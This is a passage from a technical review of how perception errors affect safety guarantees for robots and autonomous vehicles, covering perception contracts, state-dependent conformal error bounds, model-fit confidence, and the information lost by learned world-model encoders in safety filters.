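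They tested it on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to land, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun varied. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had removed much of the very dark and very bright conditions, as well as a region of normal brightness in which sun glare hid the runway markings. All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions violated it. In a similar study with a racing drone, all 20 flights in the remaining conditions succeeded and 19 of 20 in the removed ones failed. The algorithm therefore removed few safe conditions, at least in these small samples.

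The conformance figures are much lower than a worst-case proof requires. Li and colleagues aimed for 90% in the landing study and measured 92.4% on about 40,000 samples. They use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error:

true share ≥ measured share − √( ln(1/β) / 2n ).

With n = 40,000 and β = 0.001, the correction is 0.9 percentage points, so the true share would be at least 91.5%. Strictly, the inequality requires the contract to be fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. The effect is probably small, because 98.6% of the estimates in the 30 landings also conformed.

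But even 98.6% leaves about 14 non-conforming estimates in each landing. The proof holds only if there are none, so it does not cover a typical landing in the study. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because an occasional bad estimate does little harm before the next good one arrives. The direct evidence for safety is therefore the 30 successful simulations, which by the binomial formula at β = 0.00001 rule out only failure rates above 32%. For the drone, the researchers lowered the conformance target to 70% because its perception system was very sensitive.

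Like Hu's trusted inference region, the remaining conditions limit a safety claim to situations in which the estimator should work. Hu's inference score depends on the robot's state and belief, which the robot always has, but the aircraft would have to measure the ambient light and the angle of the sun before relying on its contract.

### Correcting the estimate

A contract gives the estimates to expect for a given true state. A robot in operation has only the estimate, so it needs the reverse. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to turn an estimate into a region that should contain the true value. On test data, the true value fell outside the region less than 0.2% of the time. A real quadcopter that located its landing pad by camera landed safely using these regions, while a baseline that used the plain estimates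 failed.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses such a region to replace the estimate. Among the states that could have produced the current estimate, the method selects the riskiest one that the controller could still keep safe, and passes it to the controller as the true state. If the distance to the car ahead could be anything from 15 to 20 metres, the controller acts as if it were 15. The method works with an existing controller and needs no new safety filter.

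Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe, assuming that the region always contains the true state and that any action that is safe for a riskier state is also safe for a less risky one. The second assumption is natural for the distance to another car but doubtful for position within a lane, because steering that saves a car near the left edge may take a car near the right edge off the road.

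They tested the method in a driving simulator, combining three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With the simulator's true values in place of the camera estimates, all 54 were safe. With the camera estimates, the 45 scenarios in fog or rain were unsafe and the other 9 were safe. Since the controllers were safe with the true values, none of the 45 failures would have occurred without perception errors. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and increased the average completion time of those 33 runs by 2.8%.

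In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had at some point fallen outside the region, and Miao and colleagues attribute the failures to this. The attribution is uncertain, because the true state also fell outside the region in 8.8% of their test data. Many of the 33 successful runs probably contained such moments too. The results also differ greatly between controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe in fog or rain, uncorrected | Unsafe in fog or rain, corrected |
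|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Stanley | 15 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

All three controllers used the same camera system and the same correction on the same roads in the same weather. They steered differently, so their camera images differed somewhat, but a difference of nine failures to none suggests that the controller helps determine whether a bad estimate becomes an accident. The rule for sorting accidents would still assign all 12 failures to the estimator. That is correct in the sense that the proof no longer applied, but an engineer who worked only on the camera system might miss an easier fix in the controller.

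### What a worst-case bound costs

Conformance figures usually count single estimates, but the proof needs every estimate in a run to be within the bound. If 99.9% of estimates conform and a run contains 100 of them, up to 10% of runs could include a violation. It is better to count whole runs. The engineers fix the bound, build it into the filter, and simulate fresh runs with this final filter, because the filter affects what the camera sees. They then count the runs in which the error ever exceeds the bound. If that happens in at most 1% of runs, and the control proof is correct, at most 1% of runs can become unsafe. This can greatly overstate the risk, because it again treats every violation as an accident.

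A worst-case proof makes no claim about what happens after the estimator's error exceeds the assumed bound. If the bound is 1 metre, the proof covers neither an error of 1.1 metres nor one of 10 metres. In the braking example, a slightly larger error means a slightly higher speed at the line, but the proof does not show this. Sometimes there is no error to measure because the estimator produces no estimate. In one foggy scene in Miao and colleagues' simulations, the camera system did not detect the vehicle ahead. To respond to a violation, the system needs a run-time monitor to detect it and a fallback.

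Separating estimation from control also rules out information-seeking behaviour, which robots often need when something blocks their view (*VISION-SLS*, 2026). A filter that treats the error bound as fixed does not account for the benefit of moving the robot to where it could see better. The belief-space filter does, because its safety value depends on how the belief will change.

A single bound has to cover the estimator's worst error anywhere. If a camera is accurate to 0.2 metres on clear days and 2 metres in fog, a car with one bound for both must brake as if the error were 2 metres, even on clear days. The designer can exclude fog, as Li and colleagues' algorithm would, or recalculate the bound for each observation, as GUARDIAN does for disturbances of known size. The designer can also measure the error separately in each region of the state space.

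## Reachability analysis with measured errors: a separate bound for each region

Perception errors often depend on where the robot is and how it is moving. Camera images blur at speed, and the laser beams that a LiDAR uses to measure distances reflect badly at some angles. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) therefore replaced the single error bound with a separate one for each region of the state space. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) later extended the method to regions in several dimensions.

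The bounds are inputs to a reachability analysis that takes the controller as given and calculates every state the system could reach. The analysis behind the safety value instead searches for the best action in each state.

### From recorded runs to regional bounds

The method assumes that the engineers know the physics and the controller exactly, so all the uncertainty lies in the perception error. It has six steps:

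1. Record N runs of the complete system, with the true state and the estimate at every moment.
2. Divide the state space into M regions.
3. For each run and each region, find the largest error during the time the run spends in that region.
4. Give each region i a failure probability α_i, so that these add up to the permitted total α.
5. In each region, use conformal calibration on the errors from step 3 to set a bound η_i that a new run exceeds with probability at most α_i.
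6. Starting from all permitted initial states, calculate every state the system could reach if the error stays within η_i whenever the true state is in region i.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let E_i be the event that, at some moment while the state is in region i, the error exceeds η_i. Step 5 ensures that E_i has a probability of at most α_i. The regions cover the whole state space, so if the error exceeds the local bound anywhere, at least one of the events E_i has occurred. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*), so

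P( the error ever exceeds the local bound ) ≤ α_1 + ... + α_M = α.

As long as the error stays within the local bounds, the true state cannot leave the sets calculated in step 6. It therefore stays inside them for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. If none of the sets touches a wall, the probability of hitting a wall is at most α.

In a hypothetical example, a car drives along an open road and then through a dark tunnel. The engineers have 99 recorded runs and allow a total failure probability of 10%. In every run, the largest error occurs in the tunnel.

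| Division of the 10% | Bound on the open road | Bound in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for both | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |
| 5% road, 5% tunnel | 0.20 m | 1.80 m |
| 1% road, 9% tunnel | 0.30 m | 1.65 m |

The single bound is the tenth-largest of the 99 errors, and the car has to allow for an error of that size everywhere. If the allowed failure probability is divided equally between the regions, each bound is the fifth-largest error in its region. This lowers the bound on the open road to 0.2 metres but raises the one in the tunnel, because it may now fail only half as often. Allowing the tunnel bound to fail 9% of the time reverses most of that increase but raises the open-road bound by 10 centimetres.

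Using more regions lets each bound fit the local errors more closely, but it also leaves each region a smaller share of the allowed failure probability. With 1,500 calibration runs and a total of 5%, a single bound would be the 75th-largest error. If seven regions share the 5% equally and every run visits all of them, each bound is the tenth-largest error in its region, so a few runs with large errors can make it much wider.

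Waite's and Geng's teams choose the boundaries with a genetic algorithm. It keeps the better half of a population of candidate divisions, replaces the other half with combined and randomly altered versions of those it kept, and repeats. A division scores well if its bounds are small where the system goes often and early in the run, since an early error has more time to grow. The teams use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to calibrate the bounds, which avoids the selection problem described earlier for the trusted inference region.

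### The mountain car

Both teams tested the method on a standard problem in which an underpowered car must back up the left slope of a valley to gain enough speed to climb out on the right. One neural network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second controls the car. Waite and colleagues gave the controller the true velocity because a single image does not show it. The perception network was trained on sharp images but received blurred ones during the runs, which made its errors much larger at some positions than at others.

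Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them, with a target of 95%. For comparison, they used a method that Cleaveland and colleagues published in 2024, which calibrates a different bound for each time step. These are results with the failure budget divided equally:

| Error bounds | Summed width of the reachable sets | Widest set | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
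|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 0.456 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 0.203 | 95.3% | 100 h |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 0.168 | 95.4% | 107 h |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 0.115 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| By time step (best result) | 5.508 | 0.177 | 94.2% | 48 h |

With seven regions, the summed width was 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the analysis took more than five times as long. With only two or three regions, the sets were larger than the best time-based ones. Dividing the budget unequally reduced the summed width by at most 4%, and with seven regions it did not help.

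The extra computing time comes from the boundaries between regions, because when the set of possible states crosses a boundary, a different error bound applies on each side and the program has to follow each part separately. The hours seem to be totals over 200 small pieces of the starting range, which the program ran in parallel. Together these pieces cover only a fifth of the positions from which the recorded runs started. For the full starting range, Waite and colleagues plotted the sets computed with seven regions and found them tighter than the time-based sets at every step.

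In Waite and colleagues' earlier results, using one bound for all positions gave a widest set of 0.939, more than half the length of the track. Seven regions of equal size reduced this to 0.203, and seven with optimised boundaries reduced it to 0.115. The width depends heavily on where the boundaries fall. Five equal-sized regions gave 0.520, more than twice the figure for four.

Part of the original advantage over time-based bounds came from a weak comparison. Waite and colleagues reported a widest set of 0.225 for the time-based method, which they had tuned on 100 runs. When Geng and colleagues tuned it on 200 runs, the widest set shrank to 0.177.

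Time-based bounds probably do fairly well on this problem because every run starts near the same place, so the time step largely determines the car's position. Regional bounds should have a greater advantage when runs reach the same place at different times, as cars do in traffic, but neither study tested this.

### The racing car

In the second study, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner. A neural network uses 21 LiDAR distances to estimate how far the car's position and heading deviate from a reference path. A particle filter then refines the estimate by tracking many guesses about the state and keeping those that match the measurements. The controller always steers fully left or fully right. The errors were largest near the corner, so Geng and colleagues defined the regions as boxes on the floor plan. They again generated 4,000 runs, this time with 50 steps (5 seconds) each.

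With nine regions, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres, only slightly smaller than the 2.469 for the best time-based bounds. The regional bounds did better on the distance from the wall, which matters more for safety. With them, the analysis proved a clearance of 20.95 centimetres, compared with at most 19.99 for the time-based bounds. Computing times were similar, at 212 and 196 hours.

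The errors stayed within the regional bounds in 97.5% of test runs, above the target of 95%. Geng and colleagues attribute the difference to the union bound, which adds the regional failure probabilities and so counts a run twice if it exceeds the bounds in two neighbouring regions. The regional bounds were therefore wider than a 95% guarantee needs, and Geng and colleagues suggest optimising them jointly, as the time-based method does.

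Here the controller caused most of the branching. If the possible estimates include some that call for full left and others that call for full right, the program has to follow both. To limit the work, Geng and colleagues merge branches that lie close together into one larger set:

| Maximum number of branches | Area of the sets | Proven distance from the wall | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 h |
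| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 h |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 h |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 h |

Allowing more than 100 branches did not increase the proven distance. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied.

The same car with the same estimator has a proven clearance of 9 or 21 centimetres, depending only on how long the analysis program runs. A proof can therefore fail because the analysis is too coarse, rather than because of an inference or controller failure. Engineers should rule out a coarse analysis before they redesign the camera system.

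### Widening the bound instead of rejecting the start

Regional bounds exclude no states, whereas Hu's trusted inference region excludes the starts at which inference is likely to fail. In the invented example, the car may enter the tunnel, but the analysis has to show that it is safe there with an error of up to 1.65 or 1.8 metres. If the analysis succeeds, the car needs no fallback for the tunnel and has no rejection rate there. If it fails, the engineers have no proof for any journey that includes the tunnel, however safe the open road is. They can slow the car down there, improve the camera, or exclude the tunnel after all, as Li and colleagues' algorithm excluded bad light.

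Regional bounds also add detail to the previous section's rule for sorting accidents. If the log includes the true states, an investigator can tell whether an estimate's error exceeded its bound and in which region.

The 95% in these studies is not comparable with Hu's certified safe rates, because a run can exceed an error bound without an accident. But a 5% chance of exceeding a bound is large for a safety claim, and reducing it requires more data. To reduce the total to 1%, divided equally among seven regions, the engineers need at least 699 runs through each region before the calibration gives a finite bound. To reduce it to 0.1%, they need at least 6,999 runs through each.

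The regions also separate good perception from bad only if the errors vary with the variables that define the regions. The racing car's regions are defined by its position. They would not help if dust on the sensor caused the largest errors, because every region would contain both dusty and clean runs.

Finally, the method applies only to errors with a measurable magnitude, such as a distance in metres. When a car wrongly rules out a Segway, its error has no such magnitude. The nearest equivalent for the belief-space filter would be to lower the threshold τ in regions where inference is poor, so that the filter guards against more hypotheses there. Neither Hu nor Geng and colleagues have tried this.

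### Regional bounds in a running filter

The reachability analysis works with true states, so it always knows which bound applies. A robot in operation knows only its estimate. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, solve this by also sorting the calibration data by the estimated state. (This is Bin Hu of the University of Houston, not the Hu of the pedestrian experiment.)

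In Suganda and Hu's study, one wheeled robot follows another and has to keep it in camera view, at a distance of 0.3 to 3 metres. The perception errors grow as the leader approaches the edge of the image. Suganda and Hu divide the estimated states into three zones according to how close each state is to breaking the view or distance limits. As in Geng and colleagues' method, they record the largest error in each zone during each run and use these maximum errors to calibrate one bound per zone.

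A filter based on control barrier functions uses the bounds directly. At each step, it looks up the bound for the robot's current zone and subtracts a matching margin from the barrier function, much as the braking filter in the previous section subtracts e. Near the border between two zones, the filter blends their bounds so that the margin does not jump.

Suganda and Hu permit a failure probability of 1% in the zone nearest the limits, 10% in the middle zone and 45% in the safest one. Geng and colleagues instead give regions with large errors a larger share of the failure budget, to keep the bounds there small. The union bound allows either choice because it depends only on the total. Suganda and Hu's choice accounts for the consequences of an error, since a small error can cause the system to lose the leader near the edge of the image but does little harm in the centre.

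They calibrated the bounds on 450 runs in the Gazebo robot simulator and tested four versions of the system on an oval track, with 100 trials each:

| Error bound used by the filter | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| One bound, calibrated in the safest zone | 23 |
| One bound, calibrated in the riskiest zone | 73 |
| A separate bound for each zone | 95 |

The bound from the safest zone was too small near the limits, so the robot lost the leader. The bound from the riskiest zone often left the filter with no permitted action, even when the leader was in the middle of the image. Using a separate bound for each zone avoided both problems.

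The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, a single bound calibrated on whole runs. This bound could fall between the two single bounds in the table, and a filter using it might succeed in more than 73 trials. The theorem also assumes that the calibration runs come from the same controller as the later runs, but putting the new bounds into the filter changes how the robot moves. Suganda and Hu do not report recalibrating with the finished filter.

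With these settings, the proof guarantees a success rate of only 44%, because the three failure probabilities add up to 56% and the proof counts every violated bound as a loss of safety. The trials are stronger evidence. By the binomial formula with β = 0.00001, 5 failures in 100 trials certify a failure rate of at most about 21%, but only for this simulated track.

### Separating safety from fit

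All these bounds hold only in the environment where the engineers recorded the runs. Waite and colleagues leave the transfer from a simulator or laboratory to the deployed system for future work. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by reporting both a lower bound on the probability of safe operation, assuming its model describes the environment, and the confidence that the model fits a new environment.

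Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the states and the estimates into small tiles. In each state tile, record many estimates and count how often each estimate tile occurs.
2. Replace each observed frequency with a confidence interval, to allow for the limited data. Combined with the controller and the physics, these intervals form an *interval Markov model*, which gives a range of probabilities for each move from tile to tile.
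3. Use a model-checking program to find the lowest probability of meeting the safety requirement that is consistent with all these ranges. This is the first figure.
4. Collect new estimates in the new environment. Use Bayes' theorem to work out which estimate probabilities are plausible there, and calculate how likely they are to lie within the intervals from step 2. This is the second figure.

Suppose that in one tile, the estimator was right on 80 of 100 images. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 71% to 87%. If it is also right on 80 of 100 images in the new environment, the probability that its accuracy there lies within that interval is about 96%. The probability drops to about 1% if the estimator is right on only 60 of the new images, and also if it is right on 95. A low probability therefore means that the errors have changed, possibly for the better.

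Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting either of two barriers. The agent knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the target's. They divided the area into 576 tiles and recorded 200 estimates in each. Across ten starting positions, the model's guaranteed probability of success ranged from 0.69 to 0.84.

They then checked the fit in 14 environments, with 1,000 new runs in each. In four of them nothing had changed, and in ten they had added a constant error to the estimates:

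| Environment | Actual success rate | Confidence that the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (4 tests) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Constant error of 2.45 to 3.00 units (10 tests) | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 in every test |

The second figure separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because even the smallest added error was enough to make the agent fail half the time. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes because they could not be certain whether those environments lay outside the model, so the results do not show whether the method would detect a gradual decline.

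The figures for the unchanged environments are also surprisingly low, given that the model was built for exactly those conditions. This must be due to limited data and the strict requirement that every probability in a tile lie within its interval. Each reported figure is also the median over all tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result, but the model may fit up to half of the tiles less well than the median suggests. Their theorem for new environments uses the worst-case figure instead, so a median of 0.78 does not give 78% confidence in the safety claim.

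The safety figure depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.695 at 0.75 units and 0.9998 at 0.5 units. The model checker assumes worse combinations of events when the tiles are larger. As with the merged branches in the racing study, a low figure may result from a coarse model rather than a dangerous system. Confidence in the fit tended to fall as the tiles got smaller, from 0.46 to 0.41, with a low of 0.31 in between.

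Peper and colleagues also applied the method to the mountain car, with 1,008 tiles and noisy images. They report a probability of at least 0.9991 of reaching the top within 200 steps from states such as position 0.2 at a speed of 0.07. In that state, the car has already done the difficult part, gaining speed in the valley, and is climbing the final slope at its top speed, about four steps from the goal. Even this small problem needed a model with about 23,000 transitions, and Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's main limitation.

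Despite these weaknesses, having two figures is useful because they call for different repairs. If the fit is good and the safety figure is low, the loop cannot handle errors that the engineers have already measured. They can try smaller tiles first, then change the controller or improve the estimator. If the fit is close to zero, even a high safety figure does not apply to the new environment, and the engineers have to collect new data and rebuild the model. An end-to-end test in the new environment would show a higher accident rate in either case, so it would not distinguish between the two.

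This division does not exactly match the one between inference failures and controller failures. The safety figure already includes the estimator's usual errors, so a low value can come from either component. The second figure concerns only the estimator, because Peper and colleagues assume that the physics and the controller stay the same. If the brakes wear out, the car becomes less safe but both figures stay high.

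## Experiments on learned representations: when the estimator discards what the filter needs

The estimators discussed so far report named quantities, such as a position in metres or the probability that a person is on a Segway, and an engineer who knows the true value can check them. Many newer robots don't estimate such quantities. A neural network called the *encoder* compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent representation*, and a second network predicts how those numbers will change under a given action. Together they form a *world model*. The robot plans by trying out actions in the world model, and the safety filter uses the same representation. This lets engineers guard against accidents such as spilling a drink, which are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define using positions and speeds.

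The individual numbers in a learned representation have no assigned meaning, so there are no true values to compare them with. The encoder can still fail by leaving out information the filter needs. Suppose it gives the same representation to a clear corridor and to one with a box in it. A filter that reads only the representation has to make the same decision in both. If it lets the robot drive on, the robot hits the box. If it stops the robot, it also does so in the clear corridor and looks over-cautious.

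Retraining the filter can't fix this, because the information that separates the two corridors never reaches it. An inference score computed from the same representation also lacks that information, so it can exclude the blocked corridor from the trusted inference region only by excluding the clear one too.

### Why training can drop what matters

World models often learn by predicting their own next representation. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained this way can discard information needed for control. Its example is a system in which one part settles down by itself and another grows unless the controller corrects it, like the lean of a balanced pole. The growing part does not influence the settling part, so an encoder that keeps only the settling part can still predict its own next representation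 perfectly.

Training usually includes a second term that spreads out the representations so that the encoder can't map every image to the same point. The settling part can satisfy this term too, so training can reach its best possible score with an encoder whose output no controller could use to stabilise the system.

As a remedy, Toso and colleagues propose making the network also reconstruct the robot's actions from the representations before and after them. The encoder then has to keep information about whatever the actions can influence. This helps with a pole, but it does little to make the encoder keep information about a parked van, because the car's actions don't move it.

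### Measuring the overlap

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much needless caution an encoder causes in a filter. They start from recorded actions, each labelled as safe or as a *hazard* according to what happened next. A safe action and a hazard with exactly the same representation would be the clearest sign of lost information, but representations are continuous, so no two recorded cases match exactly. Mootz et al. therefore group cases with similar representations and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

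In an invented example, two encoders sort the same 1,000 safe actions and 50 hazards into four cells each:

| Cell | Encoder A: safe actions | Encoder A: hazards | Encoder B: safe actions | Encoder B: hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 350 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 15 | 140 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

With encoder A, 600 of the 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 60%. With encoder B it is 15%.

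The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, including all the safe actions in those cells. The share of safe actions in those cells is the overlap by definition. A filter that refuses only those cells accepts no recorded hazard and refuses no other safe actions, so the minimum is achievable.

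This is a strict standard. With encoder A, the five hazards in cell 2 cause the filter to refuse 300 safe actions. A filter that was allowed to miss 10% of the hazards would accept cell 2 and refuse only 30% of the safe actions.

The overlap also depends on the partition. Putting every action in one cell gives an overlap of 100%, and giving each recorded action its own cell gives 0%, regardless of the encoder. Overlaps are therefore comparable only if they come from the same data and equally fine partitions.

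### A maze with a block in it

The experiments test the measure on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block sits in one of the maze's seven open squares. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity directly, along with two consecutive camera images, and only the images show the block. An action consists of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, it brakes the ball. An action counts as a hazard if it leads to any contact with a wall or the block, including contact while the ball brakes afterwards.

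The experiments compared three encoders. The first belongs to the planner's world model, which was trained without safety labels but with the action-reconstruction term of Toso and colleagues. The second is the same network, also trained to predict the safety labels. The third is a separate, smaller network trained only for safety. The planner always used the original world model, and only the filter's input changed.

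For each encoder, they trained a small classifier and used conformal calibration to set its threshold so that it would accept a new hazard with probability at most 2%. The 2% is a share of hazards, so it can't be compared with the certified failure rates in earlier sections, which are shares of all starts.

| | Planner's encoder | Planner's encoder with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
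| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of the hazards, as intended, but the filter that used the planner's encoder accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. Its overall rate stayed low because most hazards involve the walls, which never move, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict them. A certificate that reported only the 2% rate would be correct, but it would hide the inference failure on hazards caused by the block.

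To confirm that the encoder was responsible, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes. Within a pair, the ball's motion and the proposed action are identical, but the block's position differs, which makes the action dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. The planner's encoder gave the two scenes almost identical representations, and its filter never told them apart. In 484 pairs it refused the action in both scenes, which was needlessly cautious in the harmless one. In the other 116 it accepted the action in both, which missed the hazard in the dangerous one. Both kinds of error came from the same missing information. The block was visible in the images, so the camera did not cause the errors.

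Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped little, since the resulting filter separated only 10% of the pairs, while the filter behind the separate encoder separated 86%. The separate encoder's representation usually changed substantially when the block moved, so many of the remaining errors probably come from the classifier or its threshold. Scene pairs can therefore help engineers decide which component to repair. If moving the block leaves the representation unchanged, the encoder has discarded the block's position. If the representation changes and the decision is still wrong, the filter is the first component to check.

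Refusal rates are weaker evidence about the encoder, because a filter can be over-cautious when its encoder loses information or when its classifier uses the available information poorly. Given the simulator's full state, including the block's position, the same classifier still refused 25.9% of the safe actions, compared with 30.2% using the planner's encoder and 16.1% using the separate one. Given only the ball's position and velocity, it refused 55.6%. The planner's representation also contains almost nothing about the block, so most of the improvement from 55.6% to 30.2% probably comes from presenting the same facts in a form that a small classifier can use more easily.

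The goal rates in the table come from a test with the planner running and count only episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of these goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter using the separate encoder reduced collisions to about 7% without lowering the goal rate. The filter using the planner's encoder had even fewer collisions, about 4%, mainly because it kept braking until time ran out. Only 3% of its episodes ended with the ball hitting the block, so its excessive caution may have hidden how poorly it detected the block. The comparison is slightly uneven because the separate encoder used a different classifier in this test.

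These results come from one maze and one world model, and two of the three encoders were each trained only once. The overlap figures use 100 groups of representations and nine groups of actions. With 200 groups of representations, the overlap falls to 84–86% for the planner's encoder and 37% for the separate one. With 50, it rises to 97–100% and 52–54%. The separate encoder has the lowest overlap each time, but the order of the other two changes.

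The overlap also does not predict how many safe actions a real filter will refuse. The trained classifiers refused far fewer than the overlap would suggest, because they use the exact representation instead of its cell and are allowed to miss up to 2% of the hazards. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% bound does not cover the test in which the planner chooses the actions.

### When the camera does not show the danger

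Even a perfect encoder can't recover information the sensors didn't record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem with a real robot arm and two cooking tasks.

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. A colour camera can show melted wax but not its temperature. With a world model trained on colour images alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

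On average, the colour-only filter intervened while the wax was still below the limit, but its fallback usually left the pan on the hotplate. In an accident log, this would look like a controller failure, because the filter stepped in early enough and then took the wrong action. But the filter had learned its fallback inside a world model that represented temperature poorly. When the researchers gave this model a recorded sequence in which the arm lifted the pan safely, the model predicted overheating.

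They then trained a third world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at more varied temperatures, because the colour images still did not show how hot the wax was. The extra training had taught the fallback to lift the pan, but the filter still lacked the temperature information needed to time the lift accurately.

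Accuracy alone makes the colour camera look better than it is. A classifier correctly identified whether the wax was too hot in 87% of cases using colour images and 97% using infrared. But most of the recorded moments were safe, so a classifier can score well while missing many of the unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues also estimated normalised mutual information, which measures how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes. It was 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

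The second task was to tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only once it happens. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

The researchers then calibrated both filters to accept at most about 12% of the actions that would cause a spill. In new trials, each filter allowed a spill from the full bottle 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, which is always safe to tilt, the filter with touch allowed the pouring motion in 60% of 50 trials and the colour-only filter in 18%. The two filters were thus about equally safe, but the missing information made the colour-only filter refuse more safe actions, much as it did in the maze. The repair here is a better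 sensor, because the camera can't show whether the bottle is full, and a new encoder or filter wouldn't change that.

### Margins for a worst-case certificate

Engineers can also try to prove safety with a barrier function B that takes the latent representation as its input. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate the margin needed to cover the world model's prediction errors. Let L be the steepest slope of B, and let γ be the largest difference between the true rate of change of the representation and the predicted one. If the filter enforces the usual barrier condition on the world model, then on the real system

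(rate of change of B) ≥ −λB − Lγ.

When B has fallen to −Lγ/λ, the right-hand side is zero and B cannot fall further. The designer therefore has to add a margin of Lγ/λ. In one example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart, and B is the distance between them minus the distance that the filter enforces, so L is 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 2, the margin is 0.5, so a filter that enforces a distance of 5 guarantees 4.5. The vehicles stayed at least 4.5 units apart in a simulation in which a disturbance constantly pushed them toward each other.

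This proof assumes that B never counts a representation as safe if an unsafe state could have produced it. In a paper that preceded the maze study, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, replace this assumption with a second margin, the *fibre defect*. Consider all the states the system could reach that share one representation, and choose one of them as a reference. The fibre defect Δ is the largest amount by which the true margin g of any of these states falls below that of the reference. If B is never higher than g at the reference, then

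g(x) ≥ B − Δ.

Since B never falls below −Lγ/λ, the true margin never falls below −(Lγ/λ + Δ), where Δ takes its largest value over all representations. A designer can guarantee safety by building both amounts into the barrier function, provided the filter can still enforce the stricter condition.

In one example, B stays at 0.5 while a quantity the encoder has dropped can lower the true margin by up to 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. Making the dropped quantity less stable caused it to grow and pushed the true margin below zero, but B stayed at 0.5.

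No finite margin is enough if the dropped quantity can grow without limit and safety keeps falling as it grows. The paper demonstrates this with a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track of limited length. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. In two runs where the cart started at different positions and speeds, the representations and control inputs were identical throughout. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

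No monitor that reads only the representation and the inputs could distinguish these runs. Prediction errors would not distinguish them either, because the pole's motion can be predicted exactly without knowing where the cart is. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as prediction errors rise. Such a filter would not react here.

The researchers also trained 60 encoders on the cart and pole, half of them with an extra term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the representation. They estimated both margins and checked whether the bound would guarantee safety anywhere on the track. It would for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra term. Of the 30 without it, one let the cart leave the track, and the bound would not guarantee safety anywhere for the other 29. The typical fibre defect was 0.03 with the extra term and 0.80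 without it. The world model's prediction error did not show which encoders were better, and was on average slightly larger for those with the extra term.

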